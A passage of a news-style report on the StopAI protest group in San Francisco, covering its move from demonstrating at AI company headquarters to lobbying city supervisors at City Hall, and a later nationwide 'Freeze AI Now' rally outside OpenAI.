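Democracy Now! played only a short recording of Kaufmyn before interviewing Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which lobbies lawmakers and does not organize demonstrations. Leahy advised viewers to contact their representatives.

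### From company offices to City Hall

In April 2026 Valerie Sizemore, one of StopAI's five leaders, told Goldman that the group was still focused on protesting at the headquarters of leading AI companies. Gazetteer SF reported that by June 22 the group had begun demonstrating outside City Hall. Kaufmyn said this shift had started before Begert barred her from the area around OpenAI.

She hoped to win over all of San Francisco's supervisors, who make up the city's legislature, and especially their president, Rafael Mandelman. She had known him since he sat on the board of City College, where she was a professor and labor organizer, and he had once come to her divorce party.

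The supervisors can't impose the worldwide ban StopAI wants, but they can pass resolutions and restrict the city's own use of technology, as they did in 2019 when they banned city agencies from using facial recognition. Kaufmyn's complaints about surveillance therefore gave her something more practical to ask for. Gazetteer SF did not report a response from Mandelman.

In October 2026, other activists rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters as part of a nationwide demonstration that called for a freeze on rapid AI development and asked Congress for new regulations, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026).
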